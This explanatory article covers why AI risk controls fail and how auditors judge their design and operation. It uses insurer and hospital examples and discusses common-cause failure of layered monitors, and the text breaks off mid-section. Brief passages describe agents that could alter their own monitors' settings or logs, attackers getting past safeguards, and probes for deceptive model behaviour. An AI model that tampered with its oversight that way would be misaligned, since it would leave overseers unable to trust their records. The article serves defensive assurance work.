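# Control failure in AI risk management: why safeguards fail and how their operating effectiveness is judged

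## What controls are, and what it means for one to work

Control failure, in AI risk management, is the failure of a measure that an organisation relies on to keep an AI system's harms within limits it has accepted. Companies that build or use AI keep lists of such measures, which include limits on who can access a model, human review of its decisions, filters on its output, monitoring of its activity, and sealed environments for testing it. A listed measure can have a sound design and a written procedure and still fail, for example because an engineer switched it off for a test and forgot to switch it back on, or because its alerts went to an inbox that nobody read. Financial auditors and computer security assessors were judging whether such measures work long before anyone did so for AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

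Auditors took their definition of risk from COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), which defines it as the possibility that an event will occur and "adversely affect the achievement of objectives". (COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private American body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.) Under this definition, a company has to state its objectives before it can identify its risks. For example, if a lender uses a model to score loan applications and wants to treat men and women alike, the risk is that the model marks women down.

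A control is any technical or human measure meant to keep a stated risk within an accepted limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions in its glossary entry *security control and privacy control*, the shortest of which is "measure that is modifying risk". Taken literally, that definition excludes a filter that has stopped working, because the filter no longer modifies risk. "Meant to" is safer for studying failure because it keeps the broken filter on the list of controls, where someone may notice that it has failed.

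A safeguard is a control built into or around an AI system, such as a filter, a monitor or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards by stage. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers that block harmful output once the model is in a product, and track its use after release. They layer these safeguards so that a failure in one need not lead to harm, a strategy called defence in depth. A rule that two managers must approve every release is a control but not a safeguard. Each control should have a control owner, a named person accountable for ensuring it is carried out.

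Controls also differ in when they act:

- A preventive control stops the unwanted event. An access list that lets only six engineers load an unreleased model is one.
- A detective control finds an event that has already happened. A monitor might read the activity logs of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself) and raise an alert when the agent opens files outside its task.
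- A corrective control limits or undoes the damage, as when a company returns its customers to the previous version of a model after the new one misbehaves.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard for auditing financial controls, *AS 2201* (2007), defines only preventive and detective controls. That is reasonable for accounts, where the aim is to catch an error before the figures go out. With AI, harm often occurs as soon as an output leaves the system, so the means of undoing it matter more. A control's type can also change with its settings. An output filter that blocks text is preventive, but it becomes detective if an engineer sets it to log the text and let it through, even though its name on the list of controls stays the same.

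### Two questions about one rule

Suppose a company has a rule that every model must pass a bias test before release. In one year it releases twenty models, and an auditor finds test results on file for ten of them.

The auditor assesses design effectiveness, which is whether the rule would keep biased models away from customers if followed exactly. This involves reading the rule to check which groups the test compares, what score counts as a failure, and whether a failing score stops the release. The state of the files doesn't affect this assessment. A company could test all twenty models and never learn that they mark down older applicants, because the test compares only men and women.

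A control must also have operating effectiveness, which here means that someone able to do the test did it every time throughout the year. The population is every occasion in the period on which the control should have operated, in this case the twenty releases. Each of the ten releases without a test on file is a deviation. Either nobody ran the test, or somebody ran it and lost the result. The auditor treats these much the same, since neither leaves any evidence that the control operated. The company should care about the difference, because better filing will not help a team that skips the test. A better test will not help that team either. The practical reason for distinguishing design from operation is that problems with each need different repairs.

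Even if none of the ten untested models has drawn a complaint, that does not show that the control works. Under the PCAOB's rules for financial controls, an auditor must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. The same reasoning applies here, because the ten models may have been free of bias by luck, or they may have bias that nobody has noticed, and in both cases the control did nothing.

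Under the PCAOB's standards, a control can show some deviations and still count as effective, because internal control gives reasonable rather than absolute assurance. An auditor could argue that a control was effective if one test in twenty were missing, but not if ten were. The PCAOB adds that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works, so an auditor who opened the first eight files and found five of them empty might not need to open the rest.

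### Where the distinction comes from

COSO published its first framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The revised version defines internal control as a process that an organisation's board, managers and staff carry out, "designed to provide reasonable assurance" that it will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. It addresses the two questions with the terms "present" and "functioning". "Present" means that the parts of the system exist in its design and implementation, and "functioning" means that they continue to exist in its operations and conduct. COSO applies both terms to five broad components, including risk assessment and monitoring, and to the seventeen principles beneath them. A single rule about bias tests would be one small part of the component called control activities. COSO explains that managers weigh a control's cost against its benefit, so "functioning"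 does not mean functioning as well as possible.

The PCAOB turned the idea into instructions for testing. *AS 2201* replaced Auditing Standard No. 2, whose table of contents already had separate headings for testing design and testing operation. Under the current standard, an auditor judges design by asking whether the controls would meet the company's objectives "if they are operated as prescribed by persons possessing the necessary authority and competence". A control that should exist but doesn't is a design deficiency. The auditor judges operation by asking whether a control is operating as designed and whether the person who performs it has the necessary authority and competence.

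NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) is a manual for assessing the security and privacy controls of information systems. It defines a control assessment as determining how far the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

These definitions overlap, but they differ in ways that matter for AI. Engineers might install a filter exactly to specification and run it all year, yet it might miss most of the harmful text it was meant to catch. Under NIST's definition, the filter was implemented correctly and operated as intended but failed on outcome. The PCAOB doesn't treat outcome separately, so the same filter has a deficiency of design, because it worked as designed but didn't meet its objective. An assessor should find the fault under either definition, but NIST's wording directs attention to results. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily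 enough to judge a design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish and questions staff along the way. That may be enough for invoice approvals, but it seems inadequate for a filter that handles millions of different texts.

The PCAOB's definition is the only one of these that mentions the person who performs the control. If a junior analyst runs every bias test correctly but has no authority to hold back a release, the PCAOB counts this as a deficiency in operation, though it could equally be called a flaw in the control's design.

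The definitions also differ on how long a control must work, which is probably the most important difference. NIST's definition specifies no period. Under the PCAOB's standards, an auditor's opinion on financial controls applies to the last day of the year and must rest on evidence from a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the year. An auditor who wants to rely on a control while auditing the accounts needs evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance. This stricter standard suits AI better. An accountant can correct a March error before the books close in December, but a filter that works at the end of the year can't undo the harm from an output that reached a user in March.

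The bodies also differ over what an assessment is for. The PCAOB wants a verdict on a company's financial controls as a whole, and one serious enough weakness means they are not effective. When NIST (2021) announced a draft of its manual, it described control assessments as a way to find and rank what needs correcting, and wrote that they are not about "checklists, simple pass/fail results".

### How the idea reached AI

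Two documents published in 2023 brought this way of working into AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and has an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. NIST wants the work to continue throughout a system's life, which in effect calls for evidence of how controls operate as well as how they are designed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is closer to how auditors work. Its requirements, as listed in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, include monitoring, measurement, internal audit, management review and the correction of failures.

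ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to monitor and measure how its management system performs, but lets it decide what to measure, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. The organisation may also choose among the controls in the standard's annex, which RiskProfs counts as 38, as long as it justifies what it leaves out. Two companies can therefore both conform while measuring quite different things. An outsider who knows that a company conforms can conclude that it has an audit programme, but not how many bias tests it skipped.

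By late 2025, hardly anyone had asked whether controls at the companies building the most advanced models operated as intended. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) described outside evaluators who test particular models for dangerous abilities, and security certificates that cover some of the infrastructure. They found little evidence that anyone provided assurance (justified confidence based on an independent check) about the companies' organisational controls or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

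### Why operation is harder to judge in AI

With ordinary software, getting a control to operate reliably is the easy part. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, who can be tired or absent, provided the company maintains its computer systems properly. It also allows benchmarking, in which the auditor tests an automated control once and, in later years, may confirm that the program has not changed instead of repeating the test. If a program calculated interest correctly last year, and neither its code nor its table of rates has changed, it will calculate interest correctly this year. AI undermines nearly every assumption behind benchmarking.

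Generative AI can produce different outputs from the same input, which is why COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) treats each output as a claim that needs validation. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that a control works. Bengio and colleagues reported tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past models' safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, and *p* is about 0.067. An auditor who made one attempt would see the safeguard hold about 93% of the time. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent, and this calculation is only a rough guide to how often a single test would miss the weakness.

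The thing under test also keeps changing. Using figures from 2024, Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, or about three within one annual audit. They find that assurance about a model's own behaviour goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about the systems around it (logging, access limits) and then assurance about governance. Other changes are less visible than a new model. Someone can rewrite a model's prompt, the standing instructions that steer it, in an afternoon and may not think of this as changing a control. The PCAOB regards purchased software as especially suitable for benchmarking when the vendor does not let customers alter the code. The same arrangement works against the auditor when the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor can still change it and the customer may not hear of it.

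Bengio and colleagues write that developers build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how well they work. An auditor may therefore find no data on whether a filter worked all year.

Errors also spread differently when a model does the work of a human reviewer. A reviewer who misreads a policy mishandles only their own cases. But if a model screens 10,000 applications a day and runs with the wrong threshold for two weeks, it may mishandle 140,000 applications in the same way. An auditor who draws 25 cases at random from the whole year has more than a one-in-three chance of drawing none from those two weeks, and would then report a clean sample. The usual audit sample suits scattered human lapses but is poorly suited to finding a fault that affects every case for a short period.

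AI agents may be able to undermine the controls placed on them, a problem financial auditors already face with people. The PCAOB warns that managers can override controls and that staff can collude to get around them. Companies respond by separating duties, so that the employee who handles the cash does not also keep the books. An agent with permission to edit files, change settings or run commands may be able to alter what a control depends on, including its monitor's configuration and the logs that record its actions. It could do this without bad intent, for example by deleting logs while clearing disk space to finish a task. Before using logs to judge a monitor, an auditor has to establish whether the agent could write to them.

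## Listing the controls and writing them down so they can be tested

Testers can't test a control that isn't listed, and they will struggle to test one that is described too briefly. An organisation therefore starts with an inventory of its AI systems. It then states the risks of each system, sets an objective for each risk, chooses controls to meet the objectives, and links the risks to the controls in a table.

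Suppose an insurer rents a large language model from a vendor to draft decisions on home insurance claims. The model reads the claim form, the policy and any documents the customer has sent, and drafts a letter approving or denying the claim. About 1,000 claims arrive each week, and the model drafts denials for about 150 of them. The insurer relies on three controls: a claims adjuster reviews every denial, two people approve every change to the prompt or the model, and an analyst tests the model's accuracy once a week. An auditor could not yet test any of these controls, because nobody has written down what an adjuster must do when reviewing a denial, which changes need approval, or what level of accuracy is acceptable.

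### Finding every AI system

In its 2026 guidance on generative AI, COSO recommends that the inventory give each AI use an owner and an objective, and record its data sources, the model behind it, where it runs and how critical it is. The entry should also cover versions, changes and the other systems that depend on it. COSO sorts AI uses by what the AI does, because product names and vendors change too often to be a stable basis. It has eight capability types, and a large insurer might have all of them:

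| COSO's capability type | A possible use at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading amounts from scanned repair bills |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting an acquired company's claims into the insurer's format |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching payments to approved claims |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | An agent that requests missing documents and assigns claims to adjusters |
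| Judgement, forecasting and insight generation | Drafting the decision to pay or deny |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flagging claims that look fraudulent |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarising a policy's exclusions |
| Human–AI collaboration | A chat assistant that helps staff write emails |

The claims tool belongs to at least two of these types, since it extracts facts from documents and also makes a judgement, and COSO suggests different controls for each. For extraction, it recommends that a person check any reading whose confidence score falls below a set level. For judgement, it recommends qualified reviewers and a citation for every material output. If the insurer classified the tool only as judgement, it might never check whether the model had read the repair bill correctly, and an adjuster could carefully review a decision based on the wrong amount.

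An inventory also has to be complete, because a system missing from it gets no risk assessment, no controls and no questions from auditors. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), its internal watchdog, examined the 82 operational AI uses on the department's 2024 inventory. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports the results of the examination, which was formally an inspection and not an audit.

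USDA requires a senior official to authorise every IT system before it goes into operation, after reviewing the system's security papers and accepting the remaining risk. Of the 82 AI uses, 73 had no authorisation and did not appear in the software where the department keeps its authorisation records. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, which leaves seven in order. Without an authorisation, management had no assurance that a system's security controls were in place, although the system was not necessarily insecure.

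Even 73 may be too low. USDA compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI uses to report them once a year, and the inspectors concluded that they could not verify that such a list was complete or accurate. An employee who never sought approval for a tool has little reason to report it. The inspectors still marked the department as compliant with the federal requirement to publish an inventory every year, because that requirement concerns publication, so the mark does not show whether the list is complete or accurate.

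An auditor's findings also depend on which list they start from. An auditor who started from USDA's authorisation records would have found at most nine AI uses, seven of them with complete paperwork, and might have reported that the control had lapsed a couple of times. The inspectors started from the inventory and found that the control had hardly operated. They also selected eight uses that looked likely to affect people's rights, safety or access to services, and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether these uses were high-impact. The department's IT office had not performed or documented those reviews.

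The IT office accepted all four of the inspectors' recommendations. To keep the inventory current, it promised to introduce a checklist for all IT purchases by the end of June 2026. The checklist should catch new AI products, but not a free chatbot that staff open in a browser. It could also miss an AI feature that a vendor adds to software already in use, although the office has promised a separate process by the end of December for spotting AI introduced into authorised systems.

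COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find what it calls shadow AI, meaning tools that staff adopt outside formal oversight. But a survey, like USDA's annual request, relies on staff to report the tools they use. The insurer would do better to compare its inventory with vendor invoices and web traffic records, which can reveal tools that staff haven't reported.

### Linking risks to controls

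For each system on the inventory, the organisation states what could go wrong. COSO suggests "what if" questions for this. An insurer might ask what happens if the model denies a claim that the policy covers, or if the vendor updates the model overnight. The organisation then turns each risk into an objective that someone can check. "Decide claims fairly" is too vague, because two honest people could review the same year of claims and disagree about whether the insurer had met it.

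COSO advises companies to design preventive, detective and corrective controls for significant risks, and to settle how they will measure each control's effectiveness. The insurer's first table might look like this:

| Risk | Objective | Control | Type | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model denies a claim that the policy covers | No customer receives a denial that a qualified adjuster would overturn on the same file | Human review of every denial | Preventive | Head of claims |
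| A change to the prompt or model introduces errors | No change affects live claims before a second person has checked it | Two-person approval | Preventive | Head of claims technology |
| Accuracy falls although nobody at the insurer has changed anything | The insurer notices the fall within a week | Weekly accuracy test | Detective | Head of quality |
| The model pays a claim that the policy excludes | Wrong payments stay below 1% of the total paid | Weekly accuracy test | Detective | Head of quality |

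Matching the controls to risks reveals two gaps that were easy to miss in the list of three controls. Adjusters review only denials, so nothing stops the model from paying a claim that it should have denied. No row has a corrective control either, so if the accuracy test fails, the insurer has no stated way to find and reopen the claims that it wrongly denied the week before. COSO recommends updating the table whenever a model, its data or its settings change, not only at an annual review.

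### Choosing from a catalogue

An organisation can draw its controls from an existing catalogue. The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains and 320 assessment questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Its guidance differs by role, for example between companies that train models and those that only use them.

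The entries are objectives, however, and the user still has to turn them into controls. The output validation entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) requires organisations to validate, filter, modify or block unwanted output "as necessary", in line with their own policies and the law. The insurer could meet that requirement with an adjuster, a second model or a list of banned words. An auditor following the guidelines confirms that the company has documented scope, roles and remedial actions, and that it monitors effectiveness with regularly updated metrics, but the company chooses the metrics and the passing score. That is reasonable, since a catalogue for every industry could hardly set an accuracy threshold for home insurance claims, but adopting the catalogue does not yet give the insurer anything to test.

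Bregkou also reports how far other frameworks cover the matrix. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives and misses only 5. The EU AI Act fully covers 50 and misses 85, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion document on generative AI fully cover 18 and miss 110. These are the publisher's own figures. They measure other frameworks against the matrix, so they would not reveal anything the matrix itself left out. Bregkou explains that NIST's figure is low because its AI framework is for managing risk and was never a catalogue of controls. An insurer that follows the NIST framework therefore still has to choose its controls.

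NIST has a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is adapting it to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order on terminology.) NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive models, but in early December the project page still listed no full draft. The overlays will cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A wrongly denied claim need not compromise any of these, so even with a finished overlay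 for generative assistants, the insurer would probably need its own controls for its main risk.

American financial firms have a more specific option in the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and covers insurers, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes an official description saying that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. The framework's matrix links 230 control objectives to risk statements, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF*, so it is a good starting point for a table like the insurer's.

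Less guidance is available for the gravest risks. The Cloud Security Alliance is preparing an annex to its matrix that will cover scenarios such as the loss of human oversight, limited to what an assessor can test in production, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. The plan in May 2026 was to develop ways to validate these controls from October to December 2026, with pilot assessments to follow in the first half of 2027 (Campus Technology, *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*, 2026).

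### A control statement that someone can test

Suppose the insurer's policy on human review reads "high-risk outputs are reviewed by a human". An auditor could never establish a deviation from this rule. If a denial went out without review, the claims team could reply that it was not high-risk. If an intern glanced at a denial a week after the customer had received it, a human did review it. COSO recommends that procedures document how staff carry out a control, who is responsible for it and how the company tests it. In practice the statement has to settle who acts, on what, when and against which threshold, and then what happens to exceptions and what record remains. A better version would be:

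> Before the insurer sends any letter denying all or part of a claim, a licensed adjuster opens the claim file and reads the policy clause the draft letter cites. The adjuster approves the denial only if the clause excludes the loss and the file contains every document the customer sent. If either condition fails, or the draft cites no clause, a senior adjuster decides the claim without using the draft. The claims system stores the draft, the versions of the model and the prompt, the adjuster's name and reasons, and the times the adjuster opened the file and entered the decision.

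The first sentence defines the population, which at 150 denials a week is about 7,800 letters a year. An auditor can count these in the mailing system instead of relying on the adjusters' own records. The word "before" makes the control preventive. The statement gives two conditions for approval, so a second adjuster can repeat a review and check whether the first applied them correctly. The stored times would show if an adjuster approved forty denials in ten minutes.

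The drawback of this precision is that adjusters can no longer approve a denial without reviewing it, even when it is obviously right because the claim is a second copy of one the insurer has already paid. If the insurer wants an exemption for duplicates, it has to write one into the statement, and somebody has to check that staff use it only for duplicates.

The rule on two-person approval needs a definition of "change". COSO treats prompts, confidence thresholds and data source connections as controlled settings, with a version history, documented approval and a rollback plan. It also recommends that anyone who can configure the AI should not have authority to approve or review its output. The insurer's statement should therefore list the settings it covers and specify that an engineer proposes each change and the head of claims technology, or a named deputy, approves it. An auditor should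 take the population of changes from the version history rather than the approval forms, because a change that nobody approved has no form.

The insurer's two-person approval cannot cover changes that the vendor makes on its own servers. For these changes, COSO mentions independent verification and duties to notify the customer. The insurer could write both into its exception rule. The contract would require the vendor to announce updates, and the analyst would rerun the accuracy test before the updated model drafted any more denials. If the vendor forgot to announce an update, only the weekly test could catch it.

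The weekly test needs a passing score, but a single overall score can hide poor results on one kind of document. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team's AI tool for finding termination clauses in contracts was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much less so on scanned faxes. Suppose the insurer tests the model on 200 closed claims each week, 180 with clean documents and 20 with scans, and requires 95% accuracy. If the model gets 178 of the clean claims and 12 of the scanned ones right, it passes with 190 out of 200, despite getting 40% of the scanned claims wrong. The statement should set a minimum score for each kind of document and specify what happens if the model fails. For example, the model might stop drafting denials until it passes again, while adjusters decide those claims from scratch.

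COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for generative AI. Companies would set acceptable ranges on several measures at once, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass mark. That fits the technology better, but it also makes it easier for managers to explain away a bad result, so they should set the ranges before they see any results.

### What to keep, and when the AI is itself the evidence

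The records in the insurer's statement follow COSO's list, which covers prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, confidence scores, and the versions of the model and its configuration. For high-stakes uses, COSO adds system messages, parameters and plugins. It asks for documentation in proportion to the risk, with enough detail to show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. The output is probably the most important item for the insurer, since an auditor cannot count on recreating a disputed denial by rerunning the prompt.

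How strict the evidence must be depends on whether management relies on the AI. For financial reporting, COSO defines reliance as management's use of an AI output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. It gives the example of an AI system that matches entries in the accounts to supporting documents. Managers rely on the AI if they approve the entries after looking only at its matches, but not if the control owner redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review. When management relies on the AI, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify how it chose any sample, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. The company may keep less evidence if management does not rely on the AI.

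The same test is useful for claims. An adjuster who reads only the model's summary of a file relies on the model, even though a human has reviewed the denial, so the insurer's statement requires the adjuster to open the file. The accuracy test has the same problem if a second model grades the first one's answers, because the insurer then relies on the grader and should keep its prompt and version too.

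COSO's example of non-reliance seems too generous, though. If the control owner redoes 50 matches out of 1,000, the other 950 enter the accounts checked only by the AI. That may be tolerable in accounting, where a sample can show that the total is about right, but it would not help a customer whose wrongly denied claim fell outside the sample.

### What frontier developers have put in writing

Outsiders rarely see the internal control statements of the companies that build the most advanced models, but they can read the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In a SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They rated each framework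 from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers produced the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. The scores cover only published commitments, so a company gets no credit for controls it keeps private and can score well even if it breaks its promises. For instance, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The study does not cover the new version of Anthropic's policy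 released in February 2026.

The frameworks were weak on evidence that safeguards work. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards) succeed. Without such a figure, a company can keep testing a safeguard and never have to conclude that it has failed. The highest score for proving that these safeguards meet their thresholds was 25%. Scores were somewhat higher for measures that secure the models themselves, and Amazon scored 50% because it verifies some of its measures mathematically.

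Independent checks were also rare. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification of safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether staff had followed the procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that staff had run every required test on time without checking whether the safeguards worked.

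Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and some of the changes made the commitments harder to test. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In the next version, it wrote that it "may" update them if monitoring after release showed a need. An auditor could have recorded a failure to update as a deviation under the first wording, but not under the second. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' practices may have stayed the same or improved, but neither company published a reason for the changes that would let an outsider tell.

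## Checking the design: would the control work if it did what it says?

To check a control's design, a reviewer assumes that everyone follows the control exactly as written, then looks for ways the harm could still happen. Auditors usually begin with a walkthrough of one real case, asking at each step what could go wrong and which control would stop it.

Suppose a hospital group uses a language model, the sorter, to handle messages from patients. The sorter writes a one-line summary of each message and marks it urgent or routine. Nurses answer urgent messages within an hour and routine ones within three days. About 5,000 messages arrive each day, of which 100 are truly urgent, and the main risk is that the sorter marks an urgent message as routine. The hospital group has two controls against this. Another model, the checker, reviews every message marked routine, and each Monday a senior nurse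 checks 200 messages drawn at random from the previous week.

### Following one message

The auditor picks a message from last Tuesday. Six days after a knee operation, a patient wrote that one calf was swollen and sore, which can be a sign of a blood clot. The sorter summarised this as "sore leg" and marked it routine, and the checker agreed. The auditor finds that the checker received only the summary, which left out the operation. The hospital's documents describe the checker as an independent review, and an auditor who had read only the documents would probably have believed them.

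This is why the PCAOB has auditors use the same documents and systems as the staff during a walkthrough. Auditors usually ask questions, observe the work, inspect records and repeat the control themselves. The PCAOB also recommends asking about more than the single case being followed, because staff know about other kinds of case. A nurse might mention that some patients send only a photograph, or write in Portuguese. These cases each take a different path through the system, so each should have its own walkthrough.

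The auditor also asks the senior nurse what happens after Monday's check finds a wrongly marked message. The nurse phones the patient and corrects the mark, but nobody searches for other messages with the same fault. The hospital is missing a corrective control, which the auditor could not have found by reading documents.

### Questions that expose a weak design

A control can cover the main route to a harm and leave other routes open. The sorter can also mark a message as spam, and the software removes spam before the checker runs and the nurse's sample is drawn, so no control covers an urgent message marked as spam. To find such gaps, the auditor can list every way a message can leave the system and name the control that would catch a mistake on each route.

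A control is also weak if the system it guards against can change it. The auditor lists everything the control depends on, including its inputs, settings and logs, and asks who or what can write to each. Here the sorter writes the summary, which is the checker's only input. The hospital can easily fix this by sending the checker the original message.

Some controls rest on an assumption that was true when engineers built them and that nobody has checked since. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes linear probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal computations for signs of harmful or deceptive behaviour. Probes are fast and take little compute, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model. If a company updates the model and keeps the old probe, the probe will still produce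 scores, but they may mean very little. The control statement should name the assumption and the person who checks it. The release procedure could also block a new model version until someone has retrained and tested the probe.

### Acting before the harm is done

A control that works by detecting a problem can prevent the harm only if detection and response together take less time than the harm takes to occur. The PCAOB asks whether controls prevent or detect errors "on a timely basis" but gives no number of days. In accounting, the date the figures are published sets a natural limit. AI systems rarely have such a date, so their designers must estimate how quickly each risk could cause harm.

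At the hospital, a patient with a blood clot could come to serious harm within a day. Suppose a faulty update goes live just after the Monday check and causes both models to pass 10 of each day's 100 urgent messages as routine. The next check is seven days away, and engineers need another day to undo the update, so 80 urgent messages go into the slow queue. The weekly check fails the timing condition by about a week, even if the nurse makes no mistakes.

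The check may also miss the fault. Ten wrongly marked messages out of 5,000 is 0.2%, so the chance that a random sample of 200 contains at least one is 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%. The check would take three weeks on average to find one, and by then the fault would have affected 210 messages. Checking 200 messages every day would shorten the average to three days, which is still too slow for a patient with a blood clot.

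The hospital needs a control that acts before a message joins the routine queue. The weekly check is still worth keeping because it limits how long a fault can last, but the hospital should list it under that objective and stop counting it as protection for individual patients.

A safeguard's speed also limits which risks it suits. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a classifier trained for the purpose can check a response while the model is still generating it, so the system can stop the response partway. Human review is slow and hard to scale. However, fast detection doesn't help if nobody reads the alert until morning.

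### Two layers and the causes they share

Suppose the hospital now sends the checker the full message, and each model on its own misses 10% of urgent messages. If a miss by the sorter made a miss by the checker no more likely, 1% of urgent messages (0.1 × 0.1) would get past both models, but misses are rarely independent in this way.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several controls at once. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, divide the cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. In one example, two pressure sensors draw from the same tap. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor can detect high pressure, however well made it is. The "sore leg" summary defeated the hospital's two models in much the same way. To find coupling factors, Rausand advises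 looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location.

The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to the engineer Fleming and notes that it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model splits each component's failures into independent ones and ones that take out the whole group, and beta is the fraction that are shared. For two monitors that each miss a fraction *p* of cases, with a shared fraction *b*, this gives approximately:

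joint miss rate ≈ *b*·*p* + ((1 − *b*)·*p*)²

The first term covers cases where a shared cause defeats both monitors, and the second covers cases where both miss for separate reasons. With *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the result is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. The hospital would miss between two and three urgent messages a day instead of one.

Shared causes account for 2.0 of those 2.6 percentage points. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that even a fairly small shared contribution can dominate when the independent failure probabilities are low. The hospital would therefore gain more by making its two models less alike than by buying a third. A third model with the same shared weakness would lower the rate only to about 2.05%, because no number of such models can bring it below *b*·*p*, whereas halving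 *b* would lower it to 1.8% with two models.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the value used for *b*. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites older data with values between 7% and 40%.

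Littlewood also doubts that *b* stays constant as components improve, since removing a component's own faults may leave the shared ones in place. Suppose the hospital halves each model's miss rate to 5%. If *b* stays at 0.2, the joint rate falls to about 1.2%. But if shared causes still make both models miss 2% of cases, the joint rate falls only to 2.1%. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. Rausand points out that many common-cause models also treat the components as interchangeable. That assumption suits two identical pumps better than a model and a nurse.

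Controls can fail together even when they share no parts, because some cases are harder than others. In models Littlewood describes, two teams independently write the same program. If one program fails on an input, that input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. If each program has an average failure probability of *p*, the probability that both fail is *p*² plus the variance of the failure probability across cases. At the extreme, both programs handle 90% of cases perfectly and always fail on the other 10%, so adding the second program doesn't reduce the failure rate.

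Self-driving cars have a version of this problem. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) work on different physical principles, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that both may fail to recognise the same stationary object because the algorithms sometimes have difficulty distinguishing it from the background.

### How often different AI models make the same mistake

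A developer can easily build a monitor that shares nearly everything with the system it watches. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier can be another instance of the same model. Recent measurements suggest that buying the monitor from a different company helps less than one might expect.

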